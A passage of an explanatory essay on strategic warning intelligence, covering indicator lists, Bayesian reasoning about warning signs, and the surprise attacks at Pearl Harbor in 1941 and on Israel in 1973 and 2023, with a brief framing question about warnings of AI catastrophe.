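# Strategic surprise, warning indicators and threats without precedent

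## How warning by indicators works

Warning intelligence is the effort to detect an attack while an adversary is still preparing it, and to tell the people who can respond. Its main tool is a list of indicators. An indicator is an observable event or condition, named in advance, that should be more common before a given threat than at other times. The call-up of army reservists is a standard example. An indication is an observation that matches an indicator, such as a report that men in one border district received their call-up papers on Tuesday.

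Warning by indicators dates from about 1948, early in the Cold War, when American agencies began listing the steps that the Soviet Union might take before it went to war. Officials had learned from Pearl Harbor in 1941 that a war could open with a surprise attack and no declaration, and long-range weapons then made it more dangerous to miss the next one. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes how the method worked in practice. Cynthia Grabo was an analyst who specialised in warning from 1949 until she retired in 1980, mostly as a senior researcher for the government's interagency Watch Committee. Her book condenses three classified volumes that began with *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972).

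Her adversaries were mostly states with armies, and states had gone to war many times before. Can a method that grew out of that experience detect a danger that has never occurred? If not reliably, how much evidence is it reasonable to demand before acting on a warning of such a danger, for example that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe?

### Building the list

The analyst starts by imagining the attack and works backwards. An army that plans to cross a border must at least supply its forces for combat, move them or put them on alert, and issue the order. A larger war also requires reservists, some effort to prepare the public, and perhaps a shift of factories to military production. Each requirement breaks down into smaller steps, so "mobilisation of manpower" may fill a dozen lines. The analyst then asks which steps an outsider could see, directs collectors (agents, attachés,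 satellites, radio intercepts) towards them, and judges the reports as a whole. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, describes the same routine in four steps. Analysts of computer attacks now use it too. The *Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* from INSA, an American association of intelligence professionals, starts from an anticipated scenario and breaks it down into indicators to monitor.

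According to Grabo, analysts draw on three kinds of knowledge to compile an indicator list. Logic and long historical precedent show the steps that any country must take, and the adversary's military doctrine shows the particular form those steps will take. The third kind is the adversary's behaviour in a recent crisis, which is as valuable as its doctrine but which analysts can observe less often. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, for instance, gave Western analysts some of their best information on Soviet mobilisation, and they refined their lists as a result. Analysts learn less from a crisis that fades away, because nobody can be sure afterwards which of the preparations were real.

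A major crisis may produce only a small fraction of the steps on even a good list, and collectors will see only a fraction of those. Grabo would still keep an item that nobody expected to observe, because a collector might get lucky. Timing was a bigger problem. Early lists sorted the steps into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but these categories proved unreliable. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on the night of August 20 had moved up to the border in early May, and one regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition on May 9 before its commanders took it back. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army made all its preparations in a few days.

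### Judging the reports

Ticking off items on an indicator list does not produce a warning. Grabo is firm on this, and much of her book covers what the analyst does after the reports arrive.

One difficulty is that, by her estimate, things are "pretty normal" about 95 percent of the time. An analyst who received no current information could report every day that nothing was happening and nearly always be right. A long record of correct reassurance is therefore weak evidence that the analyst would notice a change.

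For the reports that do stand out, she proposes a simple test of how rare the reported activity is. A troop movement that also happens every summer is weak evidence of a coming war. Full national mobilisation, the creation of wartime commands and the release of nuclear weapons to field commanders hardly ever happen except before a war, so even a few such steps should greatly raise the estimated likelihood of one. Trainers of analysts call such indicators diagnostic, meaning, as Pherson Associates (2012) put it in teaching slides, that they distinguish among hypotheses.

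The absence of an expected preparation is also evidence, provided that someone looked for it. If an army would have to move fuel forward before attacking, and observers who can see its depots report no movement, the analyst has what Grabo calls a negative indication. If nobody can see the depots, the analyst does not know whether fuel has moved. Grabo warns against the phrase "we have no evidence that" in such cases because readers take it for reassurance.

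She adds five questions about motive to the physical signs. Is the leadership committed to the goal? Could force achieve it? Is the force available? Have the political options run out? Is the risk tolerable? If the answer to all five is clearly yes, an attack is likely, and she finds that this was true of the Soviet decision in 1968. But analysts who use these questions have to assume that the opponent is rational and sees the risks roughly as they do. The questions would not have led them to predict the Soviet decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, which she explains as a gross miscalculation of how the United States would react.

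### Kinds of warning

Strategic warning is notice that a kind of danger is growing, without details of when, where or in what form it will come. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is about to happen, and is specific enough to act on. In the strictest sense, it comes from radar or the front line when the attackers are already moving. Military planners also distinguish between ambiguous warning, when preparations are visible but could still have an innocent explanation, and unambiguous warning, which they expect to leave no reasonable doubt. Their plans depend on getting unambiguous warning.

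*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) illustrates the types of warning with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American and British intelligence services gave strategic warning three months ahead. The movement of Russian forces from distant military districts to the border was ambiguous warning, since Russia might have been bluffing or holding an exercise. Field hospitals near the border gave tactical warning days before the first bombardment. The invasion still surprised Germany and France because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

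That difference in reaction suggests that ambiguity depends partly on who receives the warning. Copple recalls a planning session at which American officers tried to agree on what an unambiguous sign of war would be. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they started. The Pentagon has since moved towards the terms "warning of war" and "warning of attack", which Copple considers an improvement, though one that still leaves room for wishful thinking. The resulting advice is to build plans that can start on ambiguous warning.

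Grabo had reached a similar position from the analyst's side. Officials under pressure demand more proof than anyone can obtain, because the event depends on decisions that people may not have made yet and can still reverse. In her account, a warning is a hypothesis that the analyst can confirm only when it is too late. She also does not count a warning as a success until someone acts on it. American forces in Korea first detected Chinese troops in late October 1950, and by November 15 an interagency committee had judged major Chinese intervention likely. No one ordered the advance to halt, and the Chinese offensive of November 26 nearly destroyed the allied force. Whether this was a warning failure depends partly on the definition, and *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues for a spectrum of outcomes between full success and complete failure.

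### The arithmetic

How much should one indication change an analyst's mind? Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability from the eighteenth century, gives the answer. In its simplest form it uses odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if an attack is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if no attack is coming.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any given month that a neighbour is preparing to attack, and that a call-up of reservists appears in 80 percent of true run-ups to war and in 5 percent of ordinary months. Before the call-up, the odds that the neighbour is preparing to attack are 1 to 99. The call-up multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 80 divided by 5, or 16. The new odds are 16 to 99, a probability of 16/115, or about 14 percent.

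Counting cases shows why the figure is lower than most people expect. In 1,000 such months, 10 are run-ups to war, and 8 of those show the sign. The other 990 are ordinary, but about 50 of them show it too. An analyst who sounds the alarm at every call-up will be right in 8 of about 58 cases, so about six alarms in seven are false. The indicator is good and the analyst has made no mistake. Most alarms are false because ordinary months far outnumber run-ups to war, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. If only one month in 1,000 were a run-up to war, the same sign would raise the probability to just 1.6 percent.

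How much a second sign helps depends partly on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose field hospitals appear near the border, and they too occur in 80 percent of run-ups and 5 percent of ordinary months. If the two signs are independent, meaning that within each kind of month one doesn't make the other more likely, the analyst multiplies by 16 again. The odds become 256 to 99, a probability of about 72 percent. But a large exercise might produce both a call-up and field hospitals. Suppose that, once reservists have reported, the hospitals follow in 90 percent of run-ups and 60 percent of ordinary months. The new ratio is only 1.5, and the probability rises from 14 to about 20 percent. If both reports trace back to a single rumour, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 14 percent.

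The same rule applies when observers see no indicator. If they could have seen a call-up but saw none, the probability of attack falls from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. If they could not have seen one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change.

Grabo was cautious about using such figures in live crises. She reports two exercises in which analysts applied Bayes' rule to evidence from past crises. For Korea, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of major Chinese intervention by mid-November 1950. For Cuba, the odds in mid-September 1962 were more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles being there, and they moved to even by the end of the first week of October, a week before the United States found the missiles. These results look good, but people who already know the outcome cannot recreate the confusion of the time, and an analyst who dislikes the likely result can skew the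 inputs. Grabo valued the procedure mainly because it forces people to weigh each item separately and find out where they disagree. It also requires estimates like the 80 and the 5, which is a problem when there are no past cases to take them from.

Probability alone does not determine what to do. A 14 percent chance of a nuclear attack would be an emergency, while the same chance that a neighbour will finish a road is of little interest. Grabo holds that how much a warning matters to the official who receives it depends more on the consequences than on the odds. An official who has responded to several false alarms may also make it plain that he does not want another. But some alarms only look false. The United States did not attack the missile bases in Cuba in 1962, but a Soviet analyst who had predicted an attack would not have been wrong about American intentions. Moscow withdrew the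 missiles because it thought an attack likely.

### Four degrees of novelty

Every attack is new in some respect, and the method tolerates some kinds of novelty much better than others.

The mildest form of novelty is a known adversary repeating an earlier action at a new time or place. When Soviet forces gathered around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968, American analysts went back to studies of Hungary in 1956 that hardly anyone had requested for ten years. In such cases the list of preparations still applies, and the likelihoods attached to each sign are still roughly right. Collection suffers because it may be aimed at the wrong border, and this weakens tactical warning.

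A new method used by a known actor harms warning more, because it affects an earlier step, when analysts imagine the attack. They may be right that the adversary is hostile and still watch for the wrong preparations. They may also reject good evidence because the event it points to has no precedent. Grabo describes a capable supervisor who for weeks resisted the conclusion that the Soviet Union was about to sell arms in the Middle East in the mid-1950s, arguing that it had never exported arms outside the communist world. Once there is a precedent, analysts accept such evidence faster. Analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, but after that they rarely took more than two months to accept the arrival of later units.

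When a threat comes from a new kind of actor or cause, the analyst cannot use doctrine or recent behaviour as a guide and has to rely on logic. Often no office is responsible for watching for it. The 9/11 Commission notes that earlier surprise attacks on Americans had come from major powers, whereas the men who carried out the 9/11 attacks were too few to fill a platoon. When the cause is a natural process or an accident, the five questions about motive do not apply, but there is also no enemy trying to hide the signs.

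The last degree is a class of event that has never occurred. Analysts can't count how often such an event happens or which signs came before it, but they can still count how often a proposed sign appears in ordinary times. Cold War analysts faced a version of this problem, since no two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a nuclear war. Grabo still expected the preparations for one to be unusually distinctive, including some that would probably never appear for any other reason. She could say so because people understood how the weapons worked and what a government would have to do to use them. Analysts can derive indicators from a known mechanism without any past cases, but experts who disagree about the mechanism will also disagree about the indicators.

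## Pearl Harbor, 1941

At 7:55 a.m. on Sunday, December 7, 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, its base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The two countries were at peace, and Japanese diplomats were still negotiating in Washington. According to *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946), the report of a joint congressional committee, more than 300 planes took off from six aircraft carriers. In less than two hours they caused 3,435 American casualties and destroyed or badly damaged eight battleships, seven other vessels and 188 planes. Japan lost fewer than 100 men, 29 planes and five midget submarines.

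American leaders did not expect an attack on Hawaii, although they expected Japan to start a war somewhere that week and had been reading its diplomats' secret messages for more than a year. Japan was a known adversary using a partly new method, and officers in Hawaii had described much of that method in writing beforehand.

### What American officials knew

In 1940, Army and Navy codebreakers solved PURPLE, the cipher that protected Japan's most secret diplomatic messages. The decrypts circulated under the name MAGIC, as the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* recounts. Only a small group in Washington saw them regularly. The group did not include Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, or Lieutenant General Walter Short, whose Army troops were assigned to protect the fleet in port.

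Through November, decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, known as MAGIC, showed that Japan was close to war. Tokyo told its negotiators to reach an agreement by November 25, then extended the deadline to November 29, after which it said events would take their course automatically. None of the decrypted messages named a target, because the Japanese navy had not told the diplomats its plans.

One group of messages did concern Pearl Harbor. Tokyo had long asked its consulate in Honolulu which warships were in port. On September 24 it told the consulate to divide the harbor into five areas and report the ships in each. American translators had translated the message by October 9, but nobody sent it to Kimmel. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books considered that a mistake but defended the general decision to keep diplomatic decrypts from him.

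On November 27 the Navy Department sent Kimmel a message that began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, gives the full text. The message predicted an aggressive move within days, probably a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya, or Borneo, and did not list Hawaii as a target. The same day, General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, warned Short that hostile action was possible at any moment and asked what measures he was taking. Short replied that he had alerted his command against sabotage, and no one in Washington told him that this was not enough.

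According to the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), the two commanders were relying on Washington for a timely tactical warning if Hawaii became a target, but officials there assumed that their war warning had already put the commanders on guard and did not check.

On December 3 the Navy told Kimmel that Tokyo had ordered its posts in Hong Kong, Singapore, Batavia (now Jakarta), Manila, Washington and London to destroy most of their codes. Governments rarely do this unless they expect a break in relations or war. Kimmel later said he had received similar reports several times that year. The list of cities again pointed to Southeast Asia.

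By early December, Kimmel's staff had lost track of Japan's carriers. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) reports that the Navy's radio intelligence station in the Philippines placed them in their home ports on November 26, and that American operators heard nothing from them from the next day on. Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, reported the positions of Japanese ships to Kimmel in person, according to his testimony in the U.S. Congress' *Proceedings of Joint Committee*. On December 2 he had no position for most of the carriers. Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland beside Honolulu, without Layton knowing it. Layton said he hoped someone would have sighted them before then. The Office of Naval Intelligence in Washington had just concluded that the carriers were still in home waters, but they had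 sailed on November 26 and were crossing the empty northern Pacific.

On the morning of the attack, American codebreakers decrypted an order to the Japanese ambassadors to deliver their government's final reply at 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Marshall sent another warning. The Army could not contact Hawaii by radio, so the message went by commercial telegraph and reached Short after the attack.

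Forces in Hawaii itself had two more chances to recognize the attack. Between 6:33 and 6:45 a.m., the destroyer *Ward* and a patrol plane sank a small submarine in prohibited waters outside the harbor. The base watch officer received the report at 7:12, according to the official findings in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. At 7:02, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott picked up a large group of aircraft at a mobile radar station, at a distance of 130 miles according to the Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946). They reported it to the information center and followed the planes until about 7:40, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. The lieutenant on duty at the center, Kermit Tyler, thought the planes were American B-17 bombers, which were due that morning. He had seen the plotting board in use only once before, and he told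 the Roberts Commission that it "looked to me like the usual thing". The joint committee later reprinted the commission's hearings in the U.S. Congress's *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*.

### What planners had imagined

By December 1941, the idea of a carrier raid on Pearl Harbor was almost ten years old. In a fleet exercise in February 1932, planes from two American carriers surprised the base at dawn on a Sunday. On December 30, 1940, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the Navy's shore establishment in Hawaii, wrote to Washington about the base's defences. His letter, the Fourteenth Naval District's *Situation Concerning the Security of the Fleet*, said that attacking aircraft would "undoubtedly be brought by carriers". The Secretary of the Navy raised the danger of a surprise attack with the War Department in January 1941. The War Department's reply, *Air Defense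 of Pearl Harbor, Hawaii* (1941), agreed completely that preparations were urgent, and added that Hawaii was already the best equipped of the Army's overseas commands.

The most exact forecast came from the officers responsible for air defence, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger. In an estimate of March 31, 1941, they wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters without warning from American intelligence. They thought a successful raid could keep the fleet from acting in the western Pacific for a long time. In August, Martin argued that the defenders had to find the carriers before they launched their planes, and estimated that Japan could send at most six carriers.

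The torpedoes were one new element of the attack. A torpedo dropped from a plane dives before it levels out, and Pearl Harbor is only about 40 feet deep. In February 1941 the Navy Department told Kimmel that torpedo planes needed at least 75 feet of water. British planes had torpedoed Italian battleships in the harbor at Taranto three months earlier, though in deeper water than Pearl Harbor's. A second letter in June warned that newer torpedoes could run in much less than 75 feet, but Kimmel did not put nets around his battleships. The Japanese navy fitted its torpedoes with wooden fins that kept the dive shallow, and perfected the technique only weeks before it sailed.

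The carrier force was also new. No other navy had sent out six carriers as a single striking force, let alone across more than 3,000 miles of winter ocean, refuelling on the way. Blum and Paté-Cornell note that from October 30 American naval intelligence believed Japan had assigned all its carriers to one force. It did not allow for the rest of the Japanese navy making a second attack at the same time without the large carriers. Troop convoys heading for Malaya therefore looked like evidence that Hawaii was safe, but Japan attacked both within hours of each other.

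No one turned Martin and Bellinger's estimate into a list of things to watch for. Long-range air patrols were the obvious substitute if intelligence could not be expected to detect the raiders. Kimmel had too few planes to search in every direction for long, and he was saving them for the offensive his war plan required. He sent no regular patrols to the north, where the carriers were.

### Wohlstetter's signals and noise

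The best-known explanation of the surprise comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the American military. The Pentagon at first classified her manuscript, and for a time she was not allowed to read it (RAND, *Roberta Wohlstetter*, 2019). In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she rejected the two popular explanations, negligence by the commanders and a plot by President Roosevelt, and reconstructed what evidence each official had before the attack. She called evidence that points to the coming event a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it noise.

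She starts from the fact that nearly every signal fitted more than one hypothesis. In 1941 Japan might have attacked Siberia, moved south against the European colonies, or waited. An officer could reasonably have read the message about the five harbor areas, which looks damning now, as a sign of thoroughness or of a plan for sabotage. Tokyo was also collecting ship reports from other Pacific ports, as Vice Admiral Homer Wallin recorded in *Pearl Harbor Why, How, Fleet Salvage and Final Appraisal*. The missing carriers were ambiguous too, because radio analysts had lost track of carriers earlier in 1941 when the ships were in home waters.

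The burning of codes has a high likelihood ratio as a sign of war in general. But codes are about equally likely to be burned whether the war opens at Manila or at Pearl Harbor, so the ratio between those two hypotheses is close to 1 and the burning provides almost no evidence about the target. Much of the evidence in Washington was of this kind.

Earlier alarms had also dulled attention. The Army in Hawaii had gone on alert in June 1940, and new warnings followed in July 1941, when Washington froze Japanese assets, and in October, when the government in Tokyo fell. No attack followed any of these alarms. In the week before December 7, Kimmel's staff checked seven reports of submarines near the harbor, and all were false. The same staff then received the report from the *Ward*.

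Wohlstetter's main argument is that expectation determined what counted as a signal. Observers cannot pick out evidence unless they have some idea of what they are looking for, and the Americans were looking for a landing in Southeast Asia and for saboteurs in Hawaii. Short had bunched his planes together to guard them against sabotage, which made them easy targets from the air. Tyler was expecting B-17s and assumed that the radar contact was them. The evidence was also scattered among agencies, delayed by routine, or kept from the people who needed it for fear that Japan would learn that its cipher was broken. Wohlstetter thought that the warning signs would look obvious only to people who knew the outcome, an effect that psychologists later named hindsight bias.

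The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword, which SKMurphy (2018), a consultancy's blog, excerpts at length. He called the failure an ordinary blunder by a well-informed government that was expecting trouble and "just expected wrong". Planners, he argued, tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency that nobody has considered seriously looks strange, so people think it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously. At no point do they estimate how likely it is. Schelling thought that the attack was a reasonable choice once Japan had decided on war with the United States, and that the fleet Washington had stationed in Hawaii to deter Japan had also given it a target. In his own time, he saw a danger in a "poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few dangers that were familiar but not necessarily likely. His diagnosis fits Washington better than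 it fits Bloch, Martin and Bellinger, who had considered the contingency seriously but still did not treat it as something that might happen that week.

Expectations came from more than habit. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for CIA officers, Northridge put more weight on national stereotypes and wishful thinking. Officers who doubted that Japan could carry out such a complex operation had another reason to look for an attack elsewhere.

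### Were the signals buried or missing?

According to the Israeli security institute INSS (2025), scholars before Wohlstetter mostly blamed surprise attacks on a lack of information. She instead blamed the way information was interpreted. Two later writers have argued that the older explanation was right for Pearl Harbor.

Kahn (1991), a historian of codebreaking, argued in *The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor* that the United States had failed to collect the evidence it needed, and that no intercept available before the attack mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter's "signals" were signs of war in general, and the government had understood those correctly. To learn the target, it would have needed an agent high in Japan's government, regular reconnaissance of its fleet, or the ability to read its naval codes.

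Japan used the PURPLE cipher for diplomatic messages, but its navy used a different code that American analysts could barely read in 1941. The Naval History and Heritage Command notes that no completely current English texts of Japanese naval messages were available in Hawaii until March 1942. After the war, US Navy codebreakers went back to intercepts they had been unable to read in 1941 and found that some mentioned refuelling at sea and torpedoes for shallow water. Wohlstetter, who worked mainly from the congressional hearings, knew little of this because the government still kept it secret.

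Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, tested the point by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, six months later. By the spring of 1942 the Navy could read a useful part of the Japanese naval code, and messages referred to an attack on a place called "AF". Analysts in Hawaii believed this was Midway, a small American-held atoll, but some in Washington doubted it. To find out, the garrison sent a false, unencrypted radio report that its water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, placed his three carriers in ambush, and their planes sank four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. Many of the same American analysts faced the same enemy in both cases, and Levite attributes the different outcome to better information.

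One weakness of comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway is that more than the available information had changed. By June 1942 the United States and Japan were at war, so nobody had to be persuaded that Japan would attack. Pearl Harbor had also set a precedent for a carrier raid across an ocean, which made evidence of another one easier to accept. Midway shows that specific evidence can prevent surprise in wartime, a starting point for the political scientist Erik Dahl's wider thesis about tactical intelligence. But Washington might not have believed an equally specific message in November 1941.

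Kahn and Levite seem more convincing than Wohlstetter about the weeks before the attack. Even an open-minded analyst who had read every decrypt could have concluded little more than that war was near and that Hawaii was one of several possible targets. Wohlstetter is more convincing about the last morning, when the radar contact and the report of the submarine were specific and correct warnings, but the people who received them explained them away or were slow to act. Expectations also influence what intelligence a government tries to collect. Kimmel had no reports from north of Oahu partly because he did not expect an attack from there.

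### Planning without a clear warning

Wohlstetter's practical conclusion is sound whichever side is right. Like Grabo, she stressed that an attacker can still reverse most moves, so governments should not count on strategic warning. She ended the book by insisting that "our plans must work without it". In a later paper comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, she recommended preparing a wider range of responses, including limited ones that suit ambiguous evidence and do little harm if the alarm is false. On November 27, Short could choose from three alert levels and picked the lowest, which covered sabotage.

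Blum and Paté-Cornell, who work on decision and risk analysis, built a mathematical model to determine how strong the evidence must be before an analyst should issue an alert, and applied it to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. Their imaginary analyst works in the Navy's War Plans Division and decides every twelve hours whether to issue an alert or wait for more evidence. The model takes four kinds of input.

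- **The target.** The analyst starts with probabilities for six places that the carriers might attack. After the diplomatic breakdown and reports of new task forces, Manila Bay stands at 85.5 percent and Oahu at 9.5 percent.
- **Movement.** A map divides the Pacific into triangles, and the carriers move between them at up to 27 knots, probably towards their target. The attack comes when they are within 300 nautical miles of it.
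- **The evidence.** The only new evidence is radio silence. The authors put its probability at 80 percent if the carriers are in home waters or far out in the open ocean, 50 percent if they are near a target, and 20 percent if they are near China or Japan's central Pacific islands.
- **Costs and lead time.** A surprise attack on Oahu costs 1 unit, and an alert for Oahu costs 0.00001. The defenders need two days' notice. War is less costly the later it comes, because American forces are still building up, so the analyst has some reason to wait.

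Each half-day of silence multiplies the odds that the carriers are off Manila rather than in the open ocean by roughly 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6. As the silence continues, an imminent attack on Manila becomes less likely and one on Oahu more likely. The Office of Naval Intelligence had noticed the same silence but considered only one explanation, that the ships were at home.

Even so, the probability for Oahu stays low. By December 6 the model gives only a 2.5 percent chance of an attack there within the next seven days. Yet it recommends an alert for Oahu on December 2, when the probability was too small to show on the authors' graph. The costs explain this. Leaving aside the benefit of waiting, an alert is worthwhile when

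probability of attack × cost of being surprised > cost of the alert

With the paper's figures, an alarm is justified at any probability of attack above 1 in 100,000. The model does not trigger one on November 27 because the carriers could not yet have reached Hawaii, and it assigns no value to warning earlier than the defenders need.

Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that the cost figures come from their own sense of history, since they found no document in which American commanders had weighed the cost of an alert against that of a surprise attack. The result depends heavily on the cost assigned to a surprise attack. The cost of an alert is also uncertain. One response would have been to order the fleet to sea, but both of its available carriers were away delivering planes to Midway and Wake Island. According to a U.S. Navy history, the battleships would have been highly vulnerable without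 air cover, and ships sunk in deep water would have been lost along with most of their crews.

A larger problem is how the model treats false alarms. In the model, the attack always comes eventually, so an alert can be premature but never entirely wrong, and every alert carries the same penalty. Wohlstetter's evidence suggests that the penalty grows, because each alarm without an attack makes people slower to respond to the next. An analyst who warned at 1 in 100,000 would have been warning for much of 1941.

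The paper acknowledges that the model also can't show analysts that their starting probabilities are wrong. It includes Oahu because American reports in November had cautioned that Japan might act "unpredictably", a word that in at least one case was a euphemism for an attack on the Pacific Fleet. If the analyst had left Oahu off the list of targets, the model would never have produced an alert for it, no matter how high a cost it assigned to a surprise.

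## Israel, 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on October 6, 1973, and Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, launched another on October 7, 2023. Israeli intelligence saw many of the preparations both times, and in 2023 it had held a copy of the attack plan for more than a year. Unlike American analysts before Pearl Harbor, who had little evidence that pointed to Hawaii, the Israelis had plenty that pointed to the right border. But senior officers had already ruled out such an attack, and they interpreted each new report to fit that belief.

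### The Concept

In the 1967 war, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. It held the new lines with small regular forces and relied on reservists to fight any large war. According to Copple, Israeli planners assumed that Egyptian preparations would give them 48 hours of unambiguous warning, enough to call up the reservists and move them to the border. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had promised the army he could warn it in time.

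His analysts worked from an assumption that Israelis called the Concept. The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry led by the head of Israel's Supreme Court, described its two parts: Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. In Copple's version, Egypt would also wait until it had enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking back deep into Egyptian territory.

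The Concept was based on Soviet military doctrine, which Egypt had adopted and which called for opening a war with heavy air strikes on the enemy's airfields. Zeira therefore watched the Egyptian airfields and judged that Egypt's air force could not be ready before the winter of 1973. His reasoning was consistent with Grabo's advice to base indicators on doctrine and to treat the absence of a necessary preparation as evidence.

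But Egypt needed air superiority only if it intended to defeat Israel. Hanauer and Connell (2024) explain in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute, that President Anwar Sadat wanted a limited but costly war that would force Israel to negotiate the return of Sinai. Egyptian planners had concluded that they would lose too many aircraft in a raid on the airfields, so they planned to send ground troops across the Suez Canal first instead. Egypt therefore no longer needed the bombers that Zeira correctly believed it lacked.

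### Exercises and the alert of May 1973

Egypt also made its real preparations look routine. From the late 1960s its army held a yearly exercise, Tahrir, that simulated an invasion across the canal, and Israeli analysts got used to seeing troops gather there. About a week before the war, Egypt called up four divisions of reservists for that year's exercise. On October 4 it announced it had released 20,000 of them. Israel National News' *Yom Kippur War* reports that Zeira later told the commission 99 percent of Egyptian soldiers did not know until the last minute that they were going to war.

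This kind of deception works by lowering the likelihood ratio. If Egypt calls up reservists every autumn, analysts are about as likely to see a call-up in a peaceful October as before a war, so they learn almost nothing from one. An exercise also explains several signs at once, so a call-up, troop movements and supply convoys together may be little stronger evidence of war than one of them alone.

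Some evidence did not fit an exercise. The commission noted that the Egyptian and Syrian deployments were larger than any before them. On the eve of the war, Israeli intelligence also learned that the Soviet Union was flying its advisers and diplomats' families out of Damascus. According to the sources, it was doing so because the Syrians had said that they and Egypt intended to attack Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* adds that Prime Minister Golda Meir and the chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, did not see this urgent report until 6:35 the next morning, a few hours before the attack. Zeira said he could not remember whether he had held it back. A week before the war, another report had described an Egyptian plan to cross the canal, but Zeira's officers did not pass it to Elazar because it seemed illogical.

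Elazar was in a weak position to object. In May 1973 Israeli commanders had considered an attack more likely than they did in October, and the army had gone on a costly alert, but no attack came. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, an article on why intelligence failures recur, reports that Elazar lost credibility over this and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. As a result, he could not influence them in the autumn, when he was right. Writers on warning call this the cry-wolf problem.

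It isn't clear, though, that people should ignore the next warning when an alarm isn't followed by an attack. The May alarm was evidence about how well Elazar could read Egyptian intentions, and so a reason to trust his next alarm somewhat less, but it was not evidence that Egypt had become peaceful. An adversary that sees a mobilisation may also postpone an attack it intended. The historian Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes, pointed out that intelligence services that prevent an attack this way make their own prediction false and so lose credibility.

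### What the Agranat Commission found

On Friday, October 5, military intelligence still put the probability of war at "low" or even "lower than low". At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, new information led Zeira to warn that Egypt and Syria would attack at 6 p.m. They attacked at about 2 p.m., which gave the army nine and a half hours of warning instead of the 48 the plan had assumed.

The commission blamed the intelligence failure on rigid adherence to the Concept, which had in practice become obsolete; on Zeira's promise of timely warning, for which there were "no grounds"; and on the misreading of the many reports that arrived in the last days. Zeira also had additional means of gathering information but did not use them, because he was confident that he did not need to.

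The failure spread well beyond the analysts. Because the army trusted the promise, it had never drawn up a detailed plan for the regular forces alone to hold off a full attack on both fronts. The commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, based on what was visible across the lines, and a large one by Friday morning, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. It called for the removal of Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. It cleared Defence Minister Moshe Dayan of blame because he had followed their advice.

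The attack surprised Israel's northern command less than the southern. According to JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released*, which summarises the final report, officers in the north noticed the danger from Syria, warned headquarters and strengthened their forces. They had the same official estimate as officers in the south. Keinon, however, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, describes an intelligence officer who was reprimanded for warning just before the war that Syria would attack.

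### The plan that Israel held

By 2023, political leaders, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, had come to believe that Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and did not want to risk one. Thousands of Gazans had permits to work in Israel, money was arriving from the Gulf, and Hamas appeared to prefer governing to fighting. Like the Concept of 1973, this was a plausible theory of what the adversary wanted, and for several years events seemed to support it.

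Israeli intelligence first learned of Hamas's invasion plan as a concept in 2018 and obtained a detailed version in May 2022. The plan, which Israeli intelligence named "Jericho Wall", was to overrun the IDF's Gaza Division and attack the communities behind it. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that Southern Command, the army's headquarters for the area, had prepared for a much smaller attack, with at worst several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. Most senior officers thought the document described a long-term aim that guided how Hamas built up its forces. The Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022. A Southern Command summary that November devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to an above-ground assault, which it called a "raid".

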